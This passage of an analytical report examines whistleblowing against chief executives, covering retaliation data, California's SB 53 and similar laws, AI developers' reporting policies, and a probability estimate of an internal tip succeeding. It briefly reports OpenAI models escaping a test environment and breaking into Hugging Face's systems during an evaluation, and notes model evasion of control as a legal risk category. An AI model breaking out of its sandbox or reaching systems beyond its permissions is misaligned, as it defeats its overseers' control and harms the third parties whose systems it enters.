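Keeping the reporter's name confidential may help less than hoped. In the 2008 study, 83% of well-treated whistleblowers said that few people or nobody knew they had reported, compared with 63% of those who were treated badly. But confidentiality made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for other factors. Brown and Olsen explain that the few people who do know are often in the management chain. In the 2019 study, confidentiality was nearly as strongly related to treatment as seniority was. The two results are compatible if treatment depends on who knows the name as well as how many people do. When a tip accuses a chief executive,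 hiding the reporter's name from 5,000 employees may give little protection if the general counsel can still see it.

Assessing the risks to the reporter as soon as the report arrives may help more. In the 2019 study, reporters rated their treatment by management 3.8 on average where the organisation did this, 2.8 where it waited until trouble started, and 2.5 where nobody assessed the risks. The 1.3-point difference between early assessment and none is larger than the difference between reporters who accused a non-manager and those who accused a senior manager. But organisations that assess risks early are probably better run in general, and they may do it less often when the accused is powerful. Only 8% of reporters knew of any risk assessment in their case.

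### People who have already left

Surveys of current staff miss people who have been dismissed, and people who suffer retaliation are also more likely to leave by choice. In the 2013 US survey, 55% of those who had suffered retaliation planned to leave within two years, compared with 38% of everyone who had reported misconduct and 26% of all employees. These figures measure plans rather than actual departures, but the difference suggests that surveys of current staff gradually lose the people with the worst experiences.

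Surveying only people who still have their jobs could hide part of the effect of rank. Suppose 100 people report a clerk and 100 report an executive. Of those who report a clerk, 20 face retaliation, including 2 who lose their jobs. Of those who report an executive, 40 face retaliation, including 15 who lose their jobs. A survey of those who remain finds retaliation rates of 18 out of 98 (18%) and 25 out of 85 (29%). The true risk is twice as high for those who report an executive, but the surveyed rate is only 1.6 times as high. The survey understates the difference only if senior people force out a larger share of those they retaliate against, which seems likely because they have more power to do so.

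Brown's survey partly avoids the problem, because about a quarter of its reporters described what had happened at a previous employer. But most of the participating organisations were already interested in handling reports well, so the survey may still understate how badly a typical employer behaves.

Studies that start with known whistleblowers tend to overstate how often people who report wrongdoing are harmed. The Australian Institute of Criminology (2018) interviewed 36 whistleblowers and 21 people who had dealt with their reports at length, and concluded that almost all whistleblowers suffer harm. But someone who reported a problem, saw it fixed and went back to work is less likely to think of themselves as a whistleblower or to volunteer for an interview. The named employees in Dyck and colleagues' study of large frauds, most of whom said their jobs had suffered, are also unusual, because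 their cases became public. "Almost all" is therefore too high for the typical person who reports a problem, but it may be closer to the truth for someone whose accusation against an executive becomes a public dispute.

A comparison of personnel records, like the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs, would avoid both problems if it included former employees. If each record also listed the rank of the accused, researchers could estimate much more reliably how rank affects retaliation.

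### How large the difference is

The evidence that rank matters is fairly strong. It comes from three separate surveys, managers and compliance staff saw the same pattern as reporters, and both Australian studies found an effect after controlling for the seriousness of the wrongdoing. There is also a plausible mechanism. *Why good guys finish last* (Sumanth, Mayer and Kay, 2011) notes that researchers have mainly explained retaliation by differences in power and dependence, although relatively few studies have examined when and why it occurs.

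The size of the effect is less certain. An odds ratio of about 2.7 is a reasonable estimate for accusing a senior manager instead of an ordinary colleague, but values from 1.5 to 5 are compatible with the best-controlled data. What that means for an individual depends on the overall level of retaliation, which the surveys have not settled:

| Overall level of retaliation | Accused is a non-manager | Accused is a senior manager |
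|---|---|---|
| As in the US survey for 2013 | 18% | 37% |
| As in the US survey for 2023 | About 37% | About 61% |

The second row is an estimate that assumes the differences in odds between ranks, and the mix of people whom employees report, were the same in 2023 as in 2013. The risk of retaliation is then about 1.6 times as high when the accused is a senior manager, rather than twice as high, because the same difference in odds multiplies the risk by less when it starts at 37%.

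Retaliation may differ more between organisations than between ranks. In the 2008 study, the share of whistleblowers who described bad treatment by management ranged from close to zero at some agencies to 46% at others. In the 2013 US survey, 4% of employees who reported misconduct suffered retaliation at companies with all six of the Center's signs of an effective ethics programme, against 53% at companies with none or where employees weren't sure. Part of that gap is circular, as with the reporting rates at these companies, because one of the signs is that employees can question management without fear, and someone who has just suffered retaliation is unlikely to say that they can.

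The same survey found retaliation rates of around 5% where employees thought top management would do the right thing, and 46% where they thought it would not. This comparison is again partly circular, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's good overall record will hold for a report about its chief executive. If the accusation is true, the person who sets the example for other managers has broken the rules.

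A chief executive could therefore be more dangerous to accuse than the average senior manager, since no manager ranks high enough to restrain them. An independent board could make the risk smaller by taking over decisions about the reporter's pay, duties and dismissal as soon as the report arrives. The surveys cannot settle which of these effects is stronger. **The 37% and 61% are estimates for senior managers in general, and any figure for chief executives is a guess based on them.**

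## Reporting channels at AI developers and what is known of their use

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. How often staff use these channels is unknown. OpenAI has published its reporting policy but no counts of reports, and the other leading developers appear to have published less. The best-documented complaints about an AI developer's chief executive concerned Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2023, and they went straight to directors rather than through a hotline.

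### What California's law requires

The law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the channel requirement to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each of them must:

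- provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously;
- update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response;
- share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies probably meet them now, because training runs and revenues have grown.

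A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of a model's weights that causes damage and a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors are excluded, although developers often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who is eligible.

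The danger must also be very large. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities present a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

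- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This threshold would exclude many real problems. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who saw this coming could have reported it as a catastrophic risk only if they believed the harm might reach the threshold.

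Covered employees can also use the channel to report that the company has violated SB 53, and such reports are probably more useful for tips about a chief executive. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. So an employee could report that the chief executive lied to the public about a dangerous test result, without showing that a disaster is likely. But the law does not require the channel to accept a tip that the chief executive harasses staff, or deceives the board about something unrelated to catastrophic risk. The audit committee rules for listed companies have a similar gap.

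Employees can use the channel if they report in good faith, but the anti-retaliation clause protects them only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the mistreatment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This gives reporters strong protection, since retaliation is usually hard to prove. The state's fine for retaliation is a much weaker protection, at no more than $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI.

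### When an officer or director is accused

If a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, SB 53's duty to share quarterly reports "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". The other directors must still receive the report. **If a developer obeys the law, its compliance staff cannot keep a covered report about the chief executive from the board for more than about three months.** Few of the corporate systems described earlier offer a comparable guarantee.

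However, the exception only removes the duty to show the report to the accused and does not forbid anyone from sharing it. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which otherwise follows California's law closely, prohibits a developer from sharing such a report, or any update about it, with the accused officer or director.

Neither law determines who opens the report first. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees might not use a channel run by the company's lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. Other officers must also receive the quarterly reports, and one of them could mention the allegation to the chief executive, for whom they work.

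The exception also depends on how the employee words the report, and someone reporting a danger may not know whose decision caused it. For example, a researcher might report that the company released a model after it failed a safety test, without knowing that the chief executive approved the release. Because the researcher accuses no officer, the chief executive will receive the report along with the others.

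A board would also struggle to notice a breach, because directors would not know about a report that never reached them. The reporter gets monthly updates but has no right under SB 53 to know whether the directors have seen the report. A cautious reporter could ask about this in writing through the channel, and go to California's Attorney General if there is no clear answer.

The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made an anonymous report, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees, which leaves fewer people who could have made it. SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the reporter.

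### What the state will publish

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports from covered employees. The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or the confidentiality of an employee.

These will be the first official figures of their kind, but they will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a tip that stays inside the company will presumably not appear. SB 53 also does not require the Attorney General to state how many reports concerned executives, how many led to an investigation, or how many proved correct.

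A developer with 300 covered employees would receive about five reports a year from them, on all subjects, if they reported at the median rate among NAVEX's customers (1.65 reports per 100 employees a year). Few of those would concern catastrophic risk, and fewer still would reach the state, so a low count would be poor evidence that staff have nothing to report. With so few cases, the Attorney General may also have to withhold most details to avoid identifying people.

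### Newer rules in other states and the EU

Connecticut and Illinois have copied most of California's approach:

| State law | Anonymous internal channel required from | Updates to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Monthly |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | 1 January 2027 at the latest | "Reasonable" |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Monthly |

Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The Illinois dates come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which found that the state's whistleblower provisions closely follow California's. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the one in Illinois as an advance on California. New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower provisions,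 but the state's general employment law protects some reports of danger to the public.

Congress had still not passed a law of this kind in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the pending bills. The strongest bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover warnings of any "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

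The European Union offers a reporting channel outside the company. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened a reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Reporters can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*).

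An external channel avoids the main weakness of an internal one because the people who read the reports don't work for the accused. But the tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, so it would not suit a complaint that a chief executive lies to colleagues.

### What the developers' own policies provide

Outsiders can examine only one of the five developers' policies in detail, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January. It lets employees and contractors report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Compliance team, or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that Compliance manages. Compliance aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. The company then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days.

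The main text of OpenAI's policy sets out no separate route for a report about the chief executive. The conflict check should stop an accused person from running the inquiry, but Compliance presumably answers to the chief executive, directly or through another officer. OpenAI "may" notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are, so a staff member decides whether the directors are told. After the inquiry, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. For a chief executive, that could only sensibly mean the board, and it would be better if the policy stated this.

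Safety concerns follow another procedure, which OpenAI expressly describes as not a formal investigation. Its purpose is to find out whether "the right decision makers" are making a decision with enough information. Compliance and relevant experts can conclude that they are, or can escalate the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. This is reasonable for an honest disagreement about whether a model is ready. It works badly if the concern is about the chief executive's own judgement, because the chief executive usually *is* the right decision maker. **Compliance could follow the policy exactly and close a safety concern about the chief executive without anyone investigating it.**

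Whether a report is investigated therefore depends heavily on how Compliance classifies it. OpenAI gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its main safety policy, as an example of a safety concern, but it classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If a chief executive knowingly skipped a required test, the report could fit either category, but only misconduct reports lead to an investigation. An employee with evidence of intent should state it plainly in the first report.

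The policy also provides for fewer updates than SB 53 requires. It commits Compliance only to follow up on a safety concern and tell the reporter when the review has ended, whereas SB 53 entitles a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to monthly updates. OpenAI might provide these under a separate procedure.

Even so, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, had sent OpenAI's leadership a critique of the previous version, so it was partly judging the response to its own advice.

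The others have mostly kept their policies private. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic and xAI said they had a policy but did not publish it. A campaign post, *Call on AI Companies*, also named Google DeepMind among the developers without a public policy. In an earlier round of the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), xAI said it did not publish its policy because the policy applies only to its employees. That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's published policy also covers only people who work for it. Publishing a policy lets people read it before they take a job and lets outsiders point out gaps.

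The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, commits it to letting staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer. It also commits the company to having a way of escalating reports about that officer to a director. This is the right kind of rule, but it covers only one post and breaches of one policy.

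| Developer | Full policy public | Who receives reports | Separate route for the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, managers, HR, legal | None set out; the audit committee "may" be told |
| Anthropic | No, as of 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of the scaling policy | Not known |
| Google DeepMind | No, as of 2025 | Not known, except for accounting complaints | Not known |
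| Meta | Not in the survey | Not known, except for accounting complaints | Not known |
| xAI | No, as of 2025 | Not known | Not known |

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are listed companies, so their audit committees must have procedures for handling accounting complaints, including any about the chief executive. None of the five developers appears to publish how many reports it receives, investigates or upholds.

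### The complaints about Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. The fullest sworn account of the complaints behind the dismissal is Ilya Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever was the company's chief scientist and a director at the time of the dismissal.

Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him to put his concerns in writing. He opened his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining executives and setting them against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He feared a leak, so he sent the memo as a disappearing email to three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to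 make the discussions disappear.

On this evidence, the complaints went from one executive to another and then directly to directors. They could not have gone through the Integrity Line, because OpenAI only introduced it in April 2024, according to the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*. Ordinary researchers could not easily have taken the route that Sutskever did, because he sat on the board and already knew its members. Even so, he testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

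The directors acted on the complaints without first conducting a full inquiry. Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on Murati for some of the allegations without checking them with the other people involved. Secondhand reports are often right, but they need checking, and a board that checks them before it acts is in a much stronger position when the accused contests the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat.

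The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings don't settle whether the individual allegations were true, so the case can't simply count as upheld or rejected.

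If SB 53's reporting channel had existed, it probably would not have had to accept most of these complaints. Lying to fellow executives is not a catastrophic risk, and it violates the Act only if it leads to something like a false public statement about safety or a breach of the company's safety framework.

### Surveys, resignations and dismissals

There is little evidence about ordinary staff. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. "Many" could mean a tenth of them or most, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be more worried than their colleagues. The claim is still plausible, because most of these policies are not public and SB 53's requirement to notify covered employees of their rights is new.

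*Call on AI Companies* argues that AI staff will try internal channels first, because three-quarters of the people who won awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had done so. That figure covers only people whose reports to the SEC succeeded, and presumably almost none of them worked in AI. It also doesn't distinguish using a hotline from telling a supervisor, which is how most people in other industries report.

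Individual cases show that some AI staff object internally, but they don't show how well formal channels work. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but outsiders cannot tell who is right. Her objections may never have entered the records of OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, because the company encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings. If most concerns are raised that way, a count of hotline reports would miss them and any retaliation that followed.

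The public record does not establish whether the employees who resigned from AI developers in protest during 2026 had first filed a formal report. They may have reported a problem without result, argued in meetings without filing anything, or objected to the company's whole strategy, which no investigator could substantiate as misconduct.

Agreements that restrict what employees can say about a company make it harder for outsiders to learn whether an internal report failed, since the people who know may have signed one. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

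## Estimating how a tip about an AI developer's chief executive would fare

If one employee of an AI developer sees serious misconduct by the chief executive, there is perhaps a 12% chance that this leads to an internal finding against the executive, though anything from 2% to 40% is plausible. The estimate is the product of four probabilities. Researchers have measured the first for senior managers in other industries, but the other three are largely assumptions.

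### How many tips to expect

NAVEX measured a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 83 reports a year. If 1% of them accused the chief executive, which is an assumption and not a measured share, there would be about one such report a year.

Even the measured part is probably too high for a company of this size, because small organisations raise the overall median:

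| Basis for the estimate | Reports per 100 employees | Reports a year at 5,000 employees | Reports accusing the chief executive, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 1.65 | 83 | 0.8 |
| Organisations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees | 1.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Organisations that count only phone and web reports | 1.06 | 53 | 0.5 |
| Organisations that also count conversations, emails and letters | 2.36 | 118 | 1.2 |

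The second row is the best match, and it implies one tip about the chief executive every two years. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) gives an even lower figure of 0.92 for 2024, so the low figure isn't limited to one unusual year. But rates vary widely. The middle 80% of organisations, of all sizes, receive between 0.3 and 13.6 reports per 100 employees, which would be 15 to 680 reports a year at this company.

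The 1% is a guess, because NAVEX doesn't publish the rank of the accused. Senior managers accounted for 24% of the misconduct that US employees saw in 2013, but a company has many senior managers and only one chief executive. With 50 reports a year, a share of 0.2% would mean one tip about the chief executive every ten years, and 5% would mean 25.

A board can therefore infer very little from a year without such a tip. If tips arrive at random and average one every two years, the company has a 61% chance of receiving none in a given year and a 22% chance of receiving none in three consecutive years. Mitratech's *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026) advises boards to worry more about a low count if concerns are surfacing elsewhere, such as in exit interviews or reports to regulators. AI developers should take this advice seriously, since some of their staff have gone to the press,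 to court or to the public with open letters.

A busy hotline can mislead directors too. AACMI argues that a steady flow of employment complaints persuades some independent directors that the hotline works. Of this company's 50 reports, about half would probably concern workplace conduct and only one or two accounting.

### The chance that a true case leads to a finding

Now suppose that the chief executive really has done something seriously wrong and one employee has seen it. Let:

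- r be the chance that the employee reports it;
- i be the chance that the report then reaches someone independent of the chief executive;
- v be the chance that someone then investigates;
- u be the chance that the investigator then upholds the report.

The chance of a finding is:

r × i × v × u

Each chance assumes that the tip got through the previous stage, so the chances can be multiplied even if the stages affect one another. But a company's ordinary investigation rate would be the wrong value for v, because it mostly describes tips about junior staff.

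| Scenario | Reported | Reaches someone independent | Investigated | Upheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Optimistic | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40% |
| Kind of input | Measured for senior managers elsewhere | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | |

In the 2013 US survey, 59% of people who witnessed misconduct by a senior manager reported it. The middle scenario assumes 50% for a chief executive, because reporting one is presumably more frightening than reporting the average senior manager. AI staff may also be wary of reporting. *Call on AI Companies*, from a whistleblowing campaign, cites one insider who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the company's reporting procedures and another who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them. But people who talk to such a campaign may be warier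 than their colleagues.

There is little evidence on whether a tip about the chief executive would reach someone independent. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* reports that 41% of respondents said only internal staff ran their hotline, 11% said an outside firm did, and 43% said the two shared the work. An internal auditor in the same publication praises an arrangement in which human resources, legal, compliance and others assign the investigations and review the hotline's statistics with the chief executive every quarter. That could work well for most reports but badly for one about the chief executive.

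AI developers also differ in the channels they offer for reports. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority. Another listed both of those, plus a board member or committee and an independent third party.

The middle scenario's 80% may therefore be too high. In ACFE's survey, at most 15% of the people who bypassed formal channels went first to a board or audit committee. If the other 85% tell a manager, and the manager passes the tip to someone independent 59% of the time, the 80% drops to 65% and the final result drops from 12% to about 10%. California's requirement that directors see covered reports every quarter should raise the chance, but only for the few subjects and staff that the law covers.

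Large companies answered about nine in ten of Soltes's mild inquiries, while the US Defense Department investigated 22% of complaints about senior officials. Neither is close to a tip about a chief executive, so the estimate of a 60% chance that such a tip would be investigated is little more than a point between those two figures.

A recent case at OpenAI shows how executives can answer a warning without investigating it. Two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The letter relies on a newspaper report, and the warning concerned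 a company practice, not the chief executive's personal conduct. The case is still a plausible example of how a company might treat a tip when the people who receive it want the project to continue.

**Upheld.** NAVEX's median substantiation rate of 44% may be too low for this input because it includes false reports, or too high because it omits cases closed for insufficient information. The range is therefore wide, from 30% to 80%.

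### Which input matters most

Doubling any one of the four chances doubles the result, so none of them has a special place in the formula. They differ in how uncertain they are. Changing one at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives:

| Input | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.3 to 0.8 | 7% to 19% |
| Reported | 0.3 to 0.7 | 7% to 17% |
| Investigated | 0.4 to 0.8 | 8% to 16% |
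| Reaches someone independent | 0.5 to 0.9 | 7.5% to 13.5% |

With these ranges, the chance that an investigator upholds a true report affects the result most, and the chance that the tip reaches someone independent affects it least. That ranking depends on the assumed ranges, so it is weak evidence of which input matters most. It also treats the four inputs as if a company could change one without changing the rest.

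In practice, the choice of recipient probably affects all of them. Staff may be more willing to report to a director they trust, who in turn has less reason to drop the tip and can hire an investigator from outside. Suppose that sending tips straight to such a director raises the four chances from 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.6, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.65. The result rises from 12% to 28%, although no single chance has risen by more than 15 percentage points. **Who receives the tip is therefore probably the most valuable thing for a company to change, even though that input looks the least important in the table.**

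*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes that tips go instead to an internal audit team, which would act as a trusted contact for whistleblowers and take their cases to the board. The paper describes this role as atypical for internal audit. The proposal would help most if the board, not the chief executive, set the team's budget and its head's pay.

### Several witnesses

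Other witnesses improve the odds, but not as much as a simple calculation implies. If five people see the misconduct and each has a separate 12% chance of bringing about a finding, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.12)^5 = 47%

This assumes that five different people receive, investigate and judge the five reports. In most companies, one compliance officer or general counsel would handle them all. If that person suppresses the first report to protect the chief executive, they will probably suppress the other four too.

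At the opposite extreme, the five people decide separately whether to report, but each later stage happens only once. The chance that at least one person reports is then 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, and the chance that the tip survives the later stages is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of 23%.

| Scenario | One witness | Five witnesses, five separate recipients | Five witnesses, one recipient |
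|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Middle | 12% | 47% | 23% |
| Optimistic | 40% | 92% | 57% |

If all reports go to one recipient, the estimate in the middle scenario cannot exceed 24%, however many people report. A company that encourages more staff to speak up will soon reach that limit unless it also changes how it handles their reports.

The last column could be too low if the recipient is honest, because five matching accounts are more convincing than one and should make an investigation and a finding more likely. If corroboration raised those two chances to 0.9 and 0.8, the result would be 56%, higher than for five separate recipients. *Are Your Hotline Metrics Telling the Board a Compelling Story?* (Sworek, 2025) notes that Nestlé dismissed its chief executive after anonymous hotline reports. One case doesn't give a success rate, since companies rarely publicise the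 tips they ignore, but it shows that hotlines can work against a chief executive.

A company can also let more people report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that wider coverage may strengthen accountability, but that including contractors and third parties may require extra reporting channels. For an AI developer, the extra channels seem worthwhile, because outside testers may see things that few employees see and may depend less on the chief executive for their careers.

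### What a clean record is worth

People who defend a chief executive may point out that no internal investigation has ever found against him or her. These estimates show how little that proves. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the chief executive has committed serious misconduct that one employee saw. If the channel catches 12% of such cases and never condemns an innocent person, a clean record should lower the outsider's estimate only to 8.9%:

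(0.10 × 0.88) / (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90) = 8.9%

In the optimistic scenario it falls to 6.2%, and in the pessimistic one it stays at 9.8%.

### Why an AI developer might do worse

The inputs to this estimate come from ordinary companies and government bodies, and AI developers differ from them in ways that could make a tip less likely to succeed.

An investigator usually asks which law or company policy the accused has broken. Stealing money breaks both, but an AI developer may have no rule against some of the ways a chief executive could misuse its models. For example, a chief executive might have engineers remove the usual restrictions from an unreleased model, then use it to plan how to outmanoeuvre the board. An investigator could confirm every fact in a tip about this and still close the case without finding a violation.

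The law has a similar gap. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a state policy report, notes that California already protects private employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, including internally. An employee who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal is protected only if another law, such as SB 53, covers it.

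A chief executive who wanted to falsify accounts or spy on critics has traditionally needed staff to do the work, and each of them could report it. AI agents can now do much of this work, so there may be fewer witnesses. In the middle scenario, going from five witnesses to one cuts the chance of a finding from 23% to 12%, and with no witnesses there is no tip. The loss of witnesses may be the most serious difference in the long run, because better hotlines can't compensate for it, though automatic monitoring might.

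OpenAI can end most of its employees' contracts at any time, and they could lose lucrative future payouts, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* An employee who has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 10% chance of being fired for reporting faces an expected loss of $200,000, not counting any harm to their career. But someone who has already sold a lot of shares may be freer to report than most employees elsewhere.

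Colleagues who own shares in the company may also turn against the reporter. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves if everyone gains from a model's release or a rise in the company's value. In the Australian studies, colleagues treated people who had reported senior wrongdoers no worse than people who had reported junior ones. That may not hold in a company where a scandal about the chief executive would cost every colleague money.

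Recent firings could make staff even more cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings has discouraged open disagreement. Korbak says the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

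Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones first and found disappearing messages in their chats with a researcher at another organisation. OpenAI said it objected to how the researchers handled information, so some staff may conclude that the internal hotline is the safer route. But employees who expect the company to inspect phones may doubt that any report can stay anonymous. This doubt seems likely to outweigh the hotline's apparent safety when the tip is about the chief executive.

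### Why it might do better

AI developers can record what people ask a model to do and how it responds, and these records may settle factual disputes that would otherwise depend on frightened witnesses. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its new monitoring system, in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That test concerned AI agents, but similar records could show how an executive used a model.

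NAVEX's figures give a rough idea of how much good records might help. Organisations upheld 74% of data privacy reports in 2025, compared with 32% of discrimination reports, which usually depend on motive. Using those rates as the last input in the middle scenario gives 18% and 8% respectively. Good records probably help less than this gap suggests, because many privacy reports must concern accidents that nobody denies. Logs also can't prove a violation if no rule forbids the act, and they are of little use if the chief executive can have them deleted.

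AI researchers are in demand, so they should fear losing a job less than most people do. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that an engineer who is suing xAI over his dismissal now heads a think tank on AI safety. But AIWI's case studies of technology whistleblowers include a man who remained unemployed. A new employer may also be unable to replace a researcher's shares, and may hesitate to hire someone known for accusing a chief executive.

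A board is more likely to investigate a tip that it expects would become public if ignored. In October 2026, twenty members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissed researchers and asked 11 sets of questions. Few companies of a similar size receive that much scrutiny over three dismissals.

Staff can also put pressure on leaders without a formal report. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such case, using internal Slack messages. Collective pressure can also favour the accused, as when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

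Evidence from other industries suggests that whistleblowers often succeed only after reporting outside their organisation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) took a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of them made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last one outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. In AIWI's six named technology cases, whistleblowers also moved from internal channels to external ones, and each case led to some change at the company. Neither source can show how often reporting works, because the study includes only cases in which the whistleblower succeeded and AIWI's cases are all famous.

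A successful external report may stop the misconduct, but it doesn't show that the internal channel works. It should raise the estimate for an internal tip only to the extent that fear of exposure makes directors act on such tips.

The differences between AI developers and ordinary companies might change the middle scenario like this:

| Version | Reported | Reaches someone independent | Investigated | Upheld | Result |
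|---|---|---|---|---|---|
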